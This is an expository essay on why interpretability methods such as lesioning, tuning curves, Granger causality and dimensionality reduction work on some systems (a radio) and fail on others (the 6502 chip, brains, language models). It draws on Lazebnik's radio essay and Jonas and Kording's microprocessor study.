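# Why interpretability methods succeed on some systems and fail on others

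## Systems, methods and what counts as understanding

An interpretability method is any procedure for working out, from a system's internals, how the system produces its behaviour. The term comes from artificial intelligence, where researchers look inside trained neural networks to find out why they give the answers they do, but the activity is much older. Neurologists have long inferred what a brain region does from patients who lost it to a stroke or a wound. Geneticists disable a gene and watch what goes wrong in the animal, and engineers photograph the surface of an unfamiliar chip and redraw its circuit from the pictures.

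Researchers studying brains, AI systems and microprocessors use the same few methods. They record the activity of the parts, remove parts, trace the connections between parts, or reduce many recordings to a few patterns. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) found the study of brains and the study of AI systems so close in goals, concepts and methods that they differ mainly in their material. Brain tissue is hard to get at, while a network's owner can read every number in it. The results of these methods vary widely. Removing parts one at a time can locate the faulty component in a radio. On a microprocessor, the same procedure turns up transistors that seem to exist to run one particular video game, though none of them has that purpose. Since the procedure is the same, the difference in results must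 come from the systems or from what the investigators hoped to learn about them.

### Six systems

| System | Parts | Origin | What investigators can measure | Correct account available? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor radio | About 100 components | Design | Every part, connection and voltage | Yes |
| MOS 6502 microprocessor | 3,510 transistors | Design | Every transistor and wire at every moment, in simulation | Yes |
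| Roundworm *C. elegans* | 302 neurons | Evolution | Full wiring diagram; activity of many neurons at once | Only for some behaviours |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 neurons in the brain | Evolution | Full wiring diagram of the brain; activity of chosen cell types | Only for some circuits |
| Human brain | About 86 billion neurons | Evolution, then learning | Signals averaged over many cells; single neurons in a few surgical patients | No |
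| Large language model | Billions of weights to over a trillion | Training | Every weight and every activation, exactly | No |

*Can a biologist fix a radio?* (Lazebnik, 2002), an essay by a cell biologist, uses a radio to examine the habits of cell biology. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied the standard analyses of neuroscience to a simulation of the 6502, the processor used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an Atari games console. Unlike brains, both devices have a ground truth, a correct account of how they work that does not depend on the method being tested.

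The numbers of parts in these systems are not directly comparable. The 6502 has one type of transistor, with three terminals, while the human brain has hundreds of types of neuron, and a typical neuron has several orders of magnitude more inputs than a transistor. Jonas and Kording put the chip closer to the worm than to a mouse in scale and specialisation. A weight in a language model is more like a connection between neurons than a neuron.

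The language model is the odd case in the table because investigators can measure everything in it but still have no correct account of how it works. Engineers chose its layout and training procedure, but nobody specified how it should do any particular task. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) write in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, "Neural networks aren't built; they're grown." Not knowing how the model works has an advantage when testing a method. Lindsay (2022) argues in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* that people who know the answer in advance may credit a method with a discovery when their own knowledge guided them to it. Investigators can't make that mistake with a trained network, but they need another way to check the result.

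### What a neural network is

An artificial neural network is a large calculation that consists of many copies of a small one. The small one is the neuron. It takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function $f$:

$$a = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

The $x$'s are the inputs, the $w$'s the weights and $b$ the constant; the result $a$ is the neuron's activation. A common choice of $f$ turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. For example, if a neuron has two inputs with weights of 0.5 and −1, and a constant of zero, inputs of 4 and 1 give a sum of 1, so the activation is 1. Inputs of 4 and 3 give a sum of −1, so the activation is 0. Without $f$, a long chain of weighted sums would reduce to a single weighted sum, and extra neurons would add nothing.

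Neurons sit in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's activations as its inputs. An image network takes in pixel brightnesses and outputs scores for labels such as "cat" and "dog". The weights start out random, and training sets them. A program runs examples through the network, measures how far the output is from the desired one, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error, makes all the changes together, and repeats this many times. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) notes that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students learn to understand that code. The trained network has millions of weights, which nobody feels they understand.

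A language model is a network whose training consists, at least to begin with, in predicting the next token of a text, a token being a word or a piece of one. Nearly all of today's language models have an architecture called the transformer. The model first turns each token into a long list of numbers, the embedding. This list becomes a running total. Every layer reads the total, computes something from it and adds the result back in, so that nothing overwrites what was there before. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write it as a plain sum, leaving out a rescaling step. In simplified notation:

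$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} (a_k + m_k)$$

Here $h_0$ is the embedding, $h_L$ is the total after $L$ layers, and $a_k$ and $m_k$ are what the two parts of layer $k$ add. Attention produces $a_k$ by fetching information from other tokens in the text. A block of ordinary neurons (a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP) produces $m_k$ by working on each token's total separately. In an example from *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026), a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". Attention matches the second "Aunt" with the first and carries over the word that followed the first, "Sally". The model uses the final total to compute a score for every token that could come next.

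Because the total is a sum, an investigator can ask how much any one part contributed to it. But each layer computes its contribution from the running total, so a change in an early layer alters what all the later layers add.

### Four families of method

Every analysis starts with a choice of unit, the part it treats as basic. The unit may be a transistor, a neuron or a brain region. In language models it is often a pattern across many neurons, because single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. One proposed reason is superposition, in which a model stores more properties than it has neurons.

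The most common way to study a unit is to record its activity while the system works and look for something that varies with it. A neuroscientist shows an animal bars at various angles, counts one neuron's electrical pulses at each angle and plots the counts as a tuning curve. People who study language models run large amounts of text through the model and collect the passages on which a neuron is most active. They also train probes, small classifiers that try to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a layer's activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present but, as Sawant and Krejčí note, does not show how the model uses it to produce an output.

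Lesioning addresses that gap directly. The investigator disables a part and sees what changes, which geneticists call a knockout and network researchers call ablation. This may take surgery in an animal, but in a network it takes only a line of code that sets an activation to zero. Software also allows subtler interventions, such as giving a neuron the activation it had on a different input (activation patching). If the model's answer then shifts towards its answer for that other input, the neuron carried some of the difference between the two inputs. A lesion shows that a behaviour depends on a part under the conditions of the experiment, but it may reveal little about the mechanism, just as cutting a radio's power cord stops the music without showing how the radio picks out a station.

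Tracing a system's wiring doesn't require recording its activity. It produces a list of which parts connect to which, called a netlist for a chip and a connectome for a nervous system. For a brain, this takes years of work with microscope images of very thin slices. For a network, the weights already specify the wiring, but there can be a lot of it to examine. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) covers billions of candidate connections within one model. Tracing can explain how a system works. *Deep Learning for Cognitive Neuroscience* (2019) describes how Gonçalves and Welchman trained a network to judge depth from pairs of images, one for each eye, which requires matching points between the two images. By following the strength and sign of the weights, they discovered that the network worked mainly by suppressing wrong matches, although one would have expected it to look for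 right ones.

When recordings cover thousands of units, investigators compress them. Dimensionality reduction replaces the recordings with a few time courses, chosen so that a weighted mix of them approximates each unit's activity. This works better the more the units rise and fall together. A sparse autoencoder, a tool often used on language models, is a second network trained to reconstruct the activity of the network being studied. At any moment, it represents that activity as a sum of a few features from a very large dictionary. Both techniques treat activity as a sum of simpler patterns. Jonas and Kording point out the risk of doing this with linear dimensionality reduction, since transistors, like neurons, interact in important nonlinear ways.

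### Marr's three levels

Two people can both explain a machine correctly and still misunderstand each other, because "how does it work?" covers several questions. Marr (1982), a theorist of vision, sorted these questions into three levels and illustrated them with a supermarket cash register.

Marr's top level, computational theory, covers what the machine does and why. The cash register adds prices rather than multiplying them because addition fits what shoppers and shopkeepers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, and adding nothing to a purchase should leave its price unchanged. The total should be the same whatever order the goods are in, and whether they are paid for together or in two piles. Buying an item and returning it should leave the customer with as much money as before. Marr notes that these conditions together define addition. If the register multiplied prices,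 a single free item would bring the whole bill to zero.

The middle level covers the procedure and how the machine represents numbers. With decimal numerals, the procedure might be to add the rightmost digits, carry if the sum exceeds nine, and move left. Binary numerals need slightly different steps, and Roman numerals make the job much harder. The bottom level is the physical machinery. A child with a pencil may follow the same steps as the wires and transistors in the register. Marr's favourite example of unusual machinery is a tic-tac-toe machine that never loses, built from Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set.

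The levels constrain one another only loosely, so knowing one does not settle the others. Marr had developed the idea with Tomaso Poggio, and their paper *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry* still listed four levels, with mechanisms separate from the hardware that realises them. Engineers can explain the 6502 all the way down to its transistors. The arithmetic unit adds bytes using one-bit adders, the adders consist of logic gates, and the gates consist of transistors.

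Researchers disagree somewhat about which level is missing for neural networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that people know essentially everything about the bottom level, because it is just multiplication and addition with known weights. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) say that most research on networks has concentrated on the bottom level, which suggests that the work there is unfinished. The disagreement is mostly about what "bottom level" means. He, Achterberg and colleagues mean the question of which neurons carry out which step of a procedure, and nobody can read that off the arithmetic.

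### Tests of understanding

Feeling that one understands a system is poor evidence that one does. Lindsay quotes the philosopher Carl Craver, who says the pleasure of understanding is "often indistinguishable from the pleasure of misunderstanding". It is safer to ask what people who claim to understand a system can do with it, but they may have some of the relevant abilities and lack others.

Lazebnik's test of understanding was whether someone could repair a radio. A person may well fix one by replacing a burnt component with a working one of the same kind, without knowing what the component does. The same person would not know how to fix a radio in which several undamaged components are out of tune.

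Lindsay prefers to test the hypothesis that an analysis suggests by running a new experiment that could refute it. This works well when the predictions come from a hypothesis somebody can state, but predictions can also come without one. For example, networks trained to recognise objects predict the activity of neurons in the primate visual cortex, and critics complain that such a model only replaces one black box with another.

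Researchers can sometimes control a system without understanding it, or explain part of how it works without being able to control it reliably. Kamoun (2017), in *Can a biologist fix a smartphone?*, argues that genome editors can "hack" living things without any deep understanding of them. In an experiment that Vilas and colleagues discuss, researchers had located the layers of a language model that carry a fact, but intervening there did not guarantee that they could edit the fact. Vilas and colleagues suspect that the account was incomplete because it located the fact without explaining, step by step, how the model retrieves it. Barez and colleagues conclude more generally that identifying a mechanism does not automatically bring reliable control, even when the mechanism has held up under intervention.

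Jonas and Kording describe a more demanding standard, which is to know a part's inputs, outputs and the transformation between them precisely enough that a synthetic part could replace it. Even a replacement that works may not explain how the original part does its job. An engineer could replace the adder in an eight-bit chip with a table of all 65,536 possible sums, and the chip would run as before, but the table wouldn't show how the adder carries digits. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation faithful in the full sense only if its intermediate steps match the system's, as well as its outputs.

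Rebuilding a whole system can be the easiest test of understanding to pass without insight, even though it sounds harder than the other tests. A simulation of the 6502 chip runs the original games using only the chip's wiring diagram, but Jonas and Kording's analyses of that simulation came nowhere near explaining how the chip works. A neural network can be reproduced by copying a file, which requires no understanding of the network.

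The remaining test of understanding is whether someone can give a short description of the system that is also true. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, and Lillicrap and Kording show that three rules are enough to never lose. A player who knows the rules understands something that a person with only a complete list of games does not. But a short description doesn't always help, since a .zip file is shorter than the text it encodes and nobody understands the text better for having it. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) replies that file compression does depend on some structure in the text, though not on what the text is about, so we should ask which structure a compressed description captures. This test is the closest to what most people mean by an explanation, but it is also the only one that some systems might make impossible to pass. Lillicrap and Kording knew of no short set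 of rules for judging a position in Go, and engineers who could build, copy and retrain a champion Go program could not say how it chose one move over another.

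## Radios: finding faults by removing parts

Yuri Lazebnik studied apoptosis, the orderly process by which cells kill themselves. When he became an assistant professor, researchers were discovering new components of the process almost weekly, and he feared that nothing would be left for him to find. An older colleague, David Papermaster, told him not to worry, because every field he had watched went through the same stages. At first, a few people discuss an obscure question at leisure. Then an unexpected finding suggests that the answer could lead to a drug, many more researchers rush in, and their models seem to explain everything. Later the models prove wrong and most of the drugs fail, but researchers keep publishing papers.

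By 2002, when Lazebnik published *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, biologists were writing about 10,000 papers a year on apoptosis. They had written more than 23,000 on the tumour suppressor protein p53, yet its function seemed only to grow more mysterious. Lazebnik called this David's paradox: the more facts biologists learn about a process, the less they understand it. Because the paradox affected work on single proteins as well as whole fields, he suspected a flaw in how biologists approach problems. His mathematics teacher had advised him to test an approach on a problem with a known solution, so he chose a broken transistor radio.

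### How biologists would study a radio

Lazebnik imagines biologists who know only that a radio is a box that should play music. They get funding, buy a large supply of identical working radios and open them. They sort the parts into families, such as square metal objects and round, brightly coloured objects with two legs. Because the colours vary, they test whether changing a part's colour affects the music. They find that it has little effect, but they publish many papers on the question and debate it vigorously.

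Removing parts is more productive. The biologists take out one component at a time, or fire metal particles at the radios and examine the ones that malfunction, much as geneticists damage genes at random and look for abnormal animals. A lucky postdoc finds a wire that the radio needs to play music and names it the Serendipitously Recovered Component, or Src (also the name of a real cancer gene). The wire leads to a long extendable object, the Most Important Component, or Mic. The radio plays better the longer Mic is, which gives the biologists an evolutionary explanation for why it extends. A graduate student elsewhere then finds a graphite object, the Really Important Component, or Ric, and shows that the radio can play without Mic. The two camps argue until somebody discovers a switch, named the Undoubtedly Most Important Component, that determines whether the radio needs Mic or Ric.

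All of these findings are correct. Mic is the telescopic aerial, and Ric is presumably the rod aerial inside the case, which picks up a different waveband. The radio uses one or the other depending on which band the listener selects. But ranking the parts by importance doesn't reveal that the two aerials do the same job.

Other teams crush radios to see which components end up on the same fragment, or cut the connections one by one. The biologists eventually catalogue every part, every connection and the effect of every removal, which is usually enough to repair a radio with one burnt component. Lazebnik compares this to the drug industry's search for a "target", a single faulty molecule that causes a disease.

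Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, tells a similar story about brain imaging. Imaginary neuroscientists compare 25 normal computers with 25 that have broken disk controllers, find a difference in the pattern of heat they give off, and use it to diagnose other computers, but never learn how a computer works. Brown cautions against reading Lazebnik's argument as a dismissal of biology, since molecular biology has contributed to many, if not all, of the drugs now on sale. Methods like these work when one part has failed and differs measurably from a working one, but they are much less useful when every part works and the settings are wrong.

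### A circuit that removal cannot explain

Signals from many stations reach a radio's aerial at once, each at its own frequency. To pick one out, the radio uses a coil and a capacitor connected together. The capacitor stores electric charge. When the charge flows out through the coil, the coil keeps the current going after the capacitor is empty, which charges the capacitor the other way round. The charge then flows back, and the cycle repeats like the swing of a pendulum. The circuit responds strongly only to signals close to the frequency of this swing, which is

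$$f = \frac{1}{2\pi\sqrt{LC}}$$

where $L$ is the inductance of the coil in henries and $C$ the capacitance of the capacitor in farads. For a coil of 200 microhenries and a capacitor of 365 picofarads,

$$f = \frac{1}{2\pi\sqrt{(200\times10^{-6})(365\times10^{-12})}} \approx 589{,}000 \text{ Hz}$$

or 589 kHz, towards the low end of the medium-wave band. The tuning knob changes the capacitance. At 100 picofarads, the circuit selects about 1,125 kHz.

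If the biologists remove either the coil or the capacitor, the station disappears. This tells them that both parts are essential, but nothing about frequency. They also can't assign the frequency to either part, because it depends on the product of $L$ and $C$. A coil of 400 microhenries with a capacitor of 182.5 picofarads would also select 589 kHz.

Taking a part out also changes what the remaining parts do. Wires and coils have a little capacitance of their own. If that came to 10 picofarads, the circuit without its capacitor would respond at about 3,560 kHz, far above the medium-wave band. Richard Gregory, a psychologist of perception, pointed out in an interview for Web of Stories that if a radio howls after someone removes a part, that part was not necessarily there to suppress howling, because the radio is now a different system in which each remaining part works differently.

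The biologists would learn more by adjusting the capacitor than by removing it. If they recorded which station comes in at each capacitance, they would find that quadrupling the capacitance halves the frequency, and could work towards the formula from there.

Lazebnik's mistuned radio is hard to repair by trial and error because a real radio may contain several tuned circuits that have to stay aligned with each other. Suppose it has five adjustable parts with 20 distinguishable settings each, which makes 20⁵, or 3.2 million, combinations. The parts look the same as those in a working radio and have the same connections, so the biologists can't find the fault from their catalogue. An engineer can feed a test signal into one stage, measure its output, set that stage correctly and move on to the next. If each stage has one adjustable part, this takes at most 100 trials.

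### What the engineer has

Lazebnik attributes the engineer's success to language. He complains that biologists draw a favourite protein in the middle of a diagram and connect it to everything else with two-way arrows. He also finds their prose as vague as a stock market analyst's, with no clear predictions. Every trained engineer reads a circuit diagram the same way. The diagram gives the value of each component, so engineers can calculate what the circuit will do. They can also recognise familiar arrangements, such as an amplifier, in a device they have never seen.

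Lazebnik argues that a method that fails on a simple system is unlikely to do better on a complicated one, in response to colleagues who think cells are too complex for this treatment. He also argues that biologists need equations to find out what to measure, although others say they know too little to write them. For example, biochemists calculated how fast a process should run, measured a different rate, and inferred that a step was missing, which led them to discover new enzymes.

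Language can't be the whole explanation, though. Lazebnik says his own radio stayed broken partly because he no longer had its diagram, but he was nearly certain that an engineer or a trained repairman could fix it. Such a person also benefits from the fact that a radio contains only a few types of component, whose behaviour is well known, and that a meter can measure the signal between stages. The repairer also knows what each stage is for (selecting a station, amplifying it, recovering the sound) and so what the signal should look like at each point.

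Circuit theory probably matters most for understanding a radio. Without it, someone could measure the voltage between two stages but couldn't interpret it. Brown writes that an engineer who has traced the components and drawn the circuit diagram has understood the radio, but this is only true of someone who has already studied circuits. Lazebnik's biologists haven't, so the same diagram would give them only another catalogue of parts.

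The engineers' mathematics does carry over to at least some parts of cells. Khammash (2016), in *An engineering viewpoint on biological robustness*, compared an electronic amplifier with a gene whose protein represses the gene. In the 1920s, telephone amplifiers drifted so much that somebody had to adjust them every hour. Harold Black, an engineer at Bell Labs, solved the problem by feeding a fraction $\beta$ of the output back to oppose the input. If the amplifier's own gain is $A$ (it multiplies its input by $A$), the gain with feedback is

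$$\frac{A}{1 + A\beta} \approx \frac{1}{\beta}$$

when $A\beta$ is large. With $\beta$ at 0.1, an amplifier with a gain of 100,000 ends up with an overall gain of 9.999. If its own gain falls by half, the overall gain only drops to 9.998.

The gene circuit behaves similarly, because the cell makes the protein more slowly as more of it builds up. In Khammash's example, a small rise in the production rate raises the protein level by the same percentage without feedback, but by only about a fifth as much with it. Replacing the gene's repression curve with a straight line near the steady level makes the gene circuit's equations identical to those of the earlier circuit. Knocking out the gene would show that the cell needs it to make the protein, but would reveal nothing about the stability of the protein level.

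### Does the analogy hold?

Khammash's comparison depends on knowing which quantity the circuit keeps steady. In most of biology, nobody can look this up. *Commentary on "Can a biologist fix a radio?"* (2016), a blog post about Lazebnik's essay, calls the analogy false for this reason. Engineers know what a radio and its capacitors and transistors are for because people built it, whereas biologists have to guess what a cell's parts are for. Theorists have proposed, for example, that the visual system minimises errors about the outside world, learns the statistics of natural scenes, or constantly predicts what will appear next. The post still agrees with Lazebnik that findings cannot build on one another without precise theories.

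This objection is stronger for the parts than for the whole. Lazebnik's biologists already know that a radio should play music, and they still fail. They would also need to know that playing music involves selecting one frequency out of many, so that they could look for something that does this. Engineers who lack this kind of knowledge lose much of their advantage. *mSphere of Influence* (Schultz, 2023) describes engineers who were so baffled by a circuit produced by artificial evolution that they began unplugging components at random. Once they realised it was a radio, they quickly found its parts.

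Kamoun objects that even a complete account of a device leaves some things unexplained. In his essay, aliens with unlimited funding study a smartphone until they have measured every component and signal and can model the whole phone mathematically. They still cannot say why its keyboard begins with QWERTY, a layout left over from an early typewriter that a modern phone has no particular need for. One alien works out the answer by comparing many phones, noticing that some have AZERTY keyboards, and eventually finding old typewriters in an antique shop. Organisms also carry leftovers from their ancestors, so a biologist may search in vain for the present purpose of a part. This limits what formal models can explain, but it doesn't count against using them for repairs, since the aliens know exactly how a key press puts a letter on the screen.

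Kamoun argues for editing genomes without deep understanding by comparing the work to writing software. Someone who writes an app needs to know how to interact with the phone's existing software and can ignore the electronics. The comparison makes editing genomes seem somewhat easier than it is, because phone makers design and document their software so that other people can write apps for it, and nobody has done this for a genome. Kamoun instead compares the genes of related organisms and makes educated guesses about what to change.

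Biologists can also try a very large number of changes and keep whatever works. *Real-World Synthetic Biology* describes this as the usual approach to a living system that nobody understands in detail. Biologists first design a good mass screening test and leave the design of the drug for later. Screening could even repair the mistuned radio. A machine that tried one combination of settings per second would get through all 3.2 million in 37 days and find one that worked, without anyone knowing how to tune a radio. With ten adjustable parts instead of five, the search would take more than 300,000 years, unless partial improvements in the sound could guide it. So Kamoun is right that useful changes don't always require understanding, but without it, the search time can rise very steeply with the number of parts that have to be right together.

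Bioengineers tend to use the electronic analogy with caution. All the founders of plant synthetic biology interviewed for *A pilot oral history of plant synthetic biology* considered comparing cells to circuit boards useful but limited. One of them, Nicola Patron, said, "Plants are not electronic circuits."

*Can a plant biologist fix a thermostat?* (Michael, 2025) uses Lazebnik's story to introduce a programme for redesigning plants. The thermostat is the Earth's climate, which plants could help to regulate by storing more carbon in deeper, corkier roots. Michael co-founded a company that works on this. In Michael's retelling, a biologist removes a transistor, the radio stops, and the biologist concludes that the transistor is the most crucial component. The retelling leaves out the mistuned radio, which is the case that removal handles worst.

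Michael also credits Lazebnik's call for a standard language with leading to ontologies, the controlled vocabularies that biologists use to label genes and their functions. This gives Lazebnik too much credit, since the best known of them, the Gene Ontology, dates from 1998, before Lazebnik's paper. Ontologies standardise names, but Lazebnik also wanted a quantitative language, and he had already found other proposed languages of limited value because they were not quantitative.

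For prediction, Michael looks to detailed measurements of single cells and to language models trained on DNA, which already predict features such as the sites where cells cut and rejoin a gene's RNA. Knockouts remain useful alongside these models, and gene editing puts the designs into practice. Researchers have had some success with smaller designs, using synthetic gene circuits to change the shape of a plant's roots predictably. But a trained model differs from the language Lazebnik wanted, because it can predict the effect of a change to DNA without giving a biologist the kind of explanation an engineer can get from a circuit diagram, such as why changing a capacitor moves the station.

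## A microprocessor studied as if it were a brain

Lazebnik's biologists taking radios apart were imaginary, and so are the researchers studying computers in Brown's story. In the story, a specialist in brain waves fits an electrode cap to the motherboard and finds higher voltages at the disk controller whenever the disk is in use. Researchers who measure heat notice that the processor's activity rises and falls with that of many other parts, so they call the processor a hub. One of them discovers a "resting network" in idle computers, which exists because an idle computer occasionally moves data between memory and disk. A neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers with hammer damage, picks the few whose display is faulty, and concludes that the display needs the video card. All of this is true of real computers, but Brown chose what the characters would find. Jonas and Kording ran the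 analyses on a real chip design and reported the results.

In *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation*, Jonas describes the circular problem that led to the study. Neuroscientists can't tell whether an analysis will be useful until they have the data, and they can't tell whether the data will be useful until they can test the analysis. The 6502 avoided this problem because engineers know how it works and a simulation can supply as much data as anyone wants.

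The simulation of the chip's 3,510 transistors produces about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. Jonas and Kording used three games as behaviours: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They simulated only the start-up of each game, with nobody playing. The simulator ran at about 1,000 clock cycles per second, roughly a thousandth of the real chip's speed, and nobody had yet reconstructed the hardware that reads the joystick.

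### How the chip works

Jonas and Kording wanted the analyses to lead towards the explanation of a processor that computer science students learn. The 6502 repeatedly fetches an instruction, stored as a number, from memory. A circuit called the decoder turns the instruction into electrical signals that switch other parts of the chip on or off. For an add instruction, the signals connect two numbers to the arithmetic unit and send the result to the accumulator. The accumulator is a register, a store on the chip for one eight-digit binary number. Three other registers, X, Y and S, hold counts and memory positions, and a few status bits record facts about the last result, such as whether it was zero.

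A clock keeps these steps in order. It has two phases, with one signal high while the other is low, so that a circuit can take in data during one phase and pass it on during the other. A separate read-write signal indicates whether the processor is fetching a number from memory or storing one there.

The arithmetic unit adds binary numbers column by column, as people do with decimals. In each column,

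$$s = a \oplus b \oplus c$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the two digits, $c$ is the carry from the column to the right, and $s$ is the digit to write down. The symbol $\oplus$ means "exclusive or", which gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they match. The column passes on a carry of 1 if at least two of $a$, $b$ and $c$ are 1. The adder works the same way whether the numbers stand for the position of a barrel in Donkey Kong or for a score in another game.

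### Wiring and lesions

Jonas and Kording began with the wiring diagram. They had written an algorithm that sorts neurons into types by their connections and the distances between them, and they applied it to the part of the chip that contains the X, Y and S registers. One type it found consists of clocked transistors, which hold stored digits. Another controls the flow of data between the registers and a shared set of wires. Two more consist mostly of inverters, which turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1.

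These groups are real and would be a useful starting point for an investigator. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, so they describe positions in the circuit. The two groups of inverters differ only in which of two terminals connects to ground. Current can flow either way between those terminals, so this difference probably reflects how somebody labelled the terminals. The algorithm's output also doesn't show that eight of the stored digits together make up a number.

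To lesion the chip, Jonas and Kording forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether the chip still drew the first frame of each of the three games. The lesion made no difference in 1,565 cases. Another 1,560 lesions stopped all three games, 200 stopped two, and 186 stopped only one. (The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors.) Neuroscientists call some neurons visual or auditory, and by the same reasoning they might call some of those 186 "Donkey Kong transistors".

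To see why this is a mistake, suppose that a transistor helps pass the carry from the fourth column of the adder to the fifth, and that the lesion fixes this carry at 0. The chip still gets 5 + 6 right, because that sum doesn't need the carry, but it gets 1 for 9 + 8, because the missing carry was worth 16. If Donkey Kong is the only one of the three games that needs this carry before its first frame, the transistor will count as a Donkey Kong transistor, although every program whose sums produce this carry depends on it.

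The experiment shows that with this transistor stuck, Donkey Kong fails to start but two other games do start. Concluding that the transistor is for Donkey Kong would require knowing that no other program needs it. If a fourth game were tested, some of the 186 transistors could lose their label, and some of the 1,565 "harmless" ones could be labeled as specialists for the new game. The online neuroscience course neuro4ml points out that even the same games might need those transistors after start-up.

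The lesions that stopped every game are no easier to interpret. Each lesion gives a yes-or-no result on three games, so the experiment can sort the 3,510 transistors into at most eight groups. A transistor in the clock and one in the decoder can easily end up in the same group. The kind of damage also matters. An inverter always outputs 0 if its transistor is stuck on and always outputs 1 if the transistor is removed, and some programs might survive one fault but not the other.

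The effect of disturbing a transistor also depends on when it is disturbed. Wang and Kording (2022), in *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series*, used the same simulator to disturb transistors one at a time and see which others changed within half a clock cycle. Disturbing transistor 452, which acts on the wire that distributes the clock signal, changed many other transistors at one moment, but only a few or almost none at two earlier moments. Disturbing another transistor changed no others at the moment they tested it, even though wires connect it to its neighbours.

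### Recording the transistors

To use methods designed for neurons, Jonas and Kording counted each switch of a transistor from off to on as a spike, the electrical pulse of a neuron. The records look surprisingly like recordings from a brain. They then plotted each transistor's activity against the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, some with a single peak in their tuning curves and others with more complicated curves. But they knew from the chip's design that none of the five transistors whose curves they published is directly involved in setting brightness. They suspect that the activity of these transistors changed between stages of the game, as the picture did. With 3,510 transistors to choose from, it isn't surprising that a few happened to follow the picture.

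Tuning can mislead even when the unit does carry the information. Brown imagines a neurophysiologist who lowers an electrode into the processor, finds a point that responds to certain numbers, and announces a "number representation area". The point actually carries one binary digit. For whole numbers from 0 to 15, for example, the digit worth 4 is on for 4 to 7 and for 12 to 15, so its tuning curve has two humps. The digits next to it have different curves. All the curves are accurate, but someone who didn't think of binary numbers would see only odd preferences.

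Jonas and Kording next measured how 64 transistors with typical levels of activity varied together during the first tenth of a second of Space Invaders. Most pairs were only very weakly correlated, but a model that treated the transistors as independent was badly wrong about how often many of them would switch together. Neuroscientists have found the same combination of weakly correlated pairs and strongly correlated groups in neurons, and they often expect to learn something from it about how neurons interact.

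The adder's formula shows how checking wires in pairs can mislead. Without the incoming carry, the formula is $s = a \oplus b$. If $a$ and $b$ are random, like two coin flips, then $s$ is 1 half the time whatever the value of $a$, and the same is true for $b$. So $s has no correlation with either input, even though the two inputs together determine it. An investigator who checked the three wires in pairs would find no sign that they belong to one circuit.

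Brain researchers also record the combined activity of whole regions, using electrodes or scanners. Jonas and Kording imitated this by averaging the switching of nearby transistors. Each region had its own rhythms, and their strength fell with frequency roughly as it does in brains. Some neuroscientists take this pattern as a sign that a brain keeps itself on the boundary between order and disorder, but that explanation is very implausible for a 6502. Others link brain rhythms to the biophysics of the cells, but the chip produced a similarly rich mix with only one kind of part. The rhythms do reflect repetition in what the chip is doing, but their frequencies and locations are side effects, and we can learn little from them about how information moves through it.

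### Looking for causes and shared signals

Granger causality is a statistical method that many neuroscientists use to work out which brain regions influence which. It compares two ways of predicting a signal $Y$. One uses only the past of $Y$, and the other adds the past of a second signal $X$:

$$Y_t = \sum_{i=1}^{p} a_i Y_{t-i} + e_t$$

$$Y_t = \sum_{i=1}^{p} a'_i Y_{t-i} + \sum_{i=1}^{p} b_i X_{t-i} + e'_t$$

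Here $p$ is the number of past steps, the $a$'s and $b$'s are weights fitted to the data, and $e_t$ and $e'_t$ are the errors. If adding $X$ makes the errors clearly smaller, $X$ "Granger-causes" $Y$. Despite the name, $X$ can help to predict $Y$ without acting on it, since the two signals may have a common cause, such as a clock.

Jonas and Kording applied a version of this method to five regions of the chip. It correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator and that the decoder affects the status bits. But when the chip ran Donkey Kong, the method also falsely showed communication between two independent parts of the decoder, and when it ran Pitfall, the method missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. An investigator without the circuit diagram could not have told the real connections from the false one. Jonas and Kording also had the advantage of knowing the function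 of each circuit they recorded from, which is hard to achieve in a brain.

Wang and Kording measured how well such methods do on individual transistors. They used the results of their disturbance experiments as the correct answers, because the wiring diagram doesn't show which of two connected transistors affects the other. Cause-and-effect pairs were rare, making up only about 300 of 36,000 pairs in one stretch of the simulation. They scored each method by roughly what share of the pairs it picked out were real, averaged over stricter and looser cut-offs. On Donkey Kong, Granger causality scored 0.13 out of 1, no better than plain correlation. It reached 0.81 on another common score, mainly because that score gives credit for rejecting unrelated pairs, which were the vast majority.

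They also trained a neural network to recognise cause and effect from examples. It learned from one half of the chip's transistors and scored 0.48 on the other half. Without further training, it did about as well on the other two games. So the recordings contain much more information about causes than the standard methods extract. But training the network required the results of many disturbance experiments on the same chip, and training one for a brain would require similar experiments on neurons.

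The most successful of Jonas and Kording's own analyses was dimensionality reduction. They put the activity of all the transistors into a large table $X$, with a row for each transistor and a column for each moment, and approximated it by a product of two much smaller tables:

$$X \approx WH$$

$H$ contains a few time courses, and $W$ lists how strongly each transistor follows each of them. Neither table may contain negative numbers, so the method is called non-negative matrix factorisation. Jonas and Kording chose six time courses because that number gave the clearest results, then compared them with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Two of the six matched the two phases of the clock, and a third matched the read-write signal.

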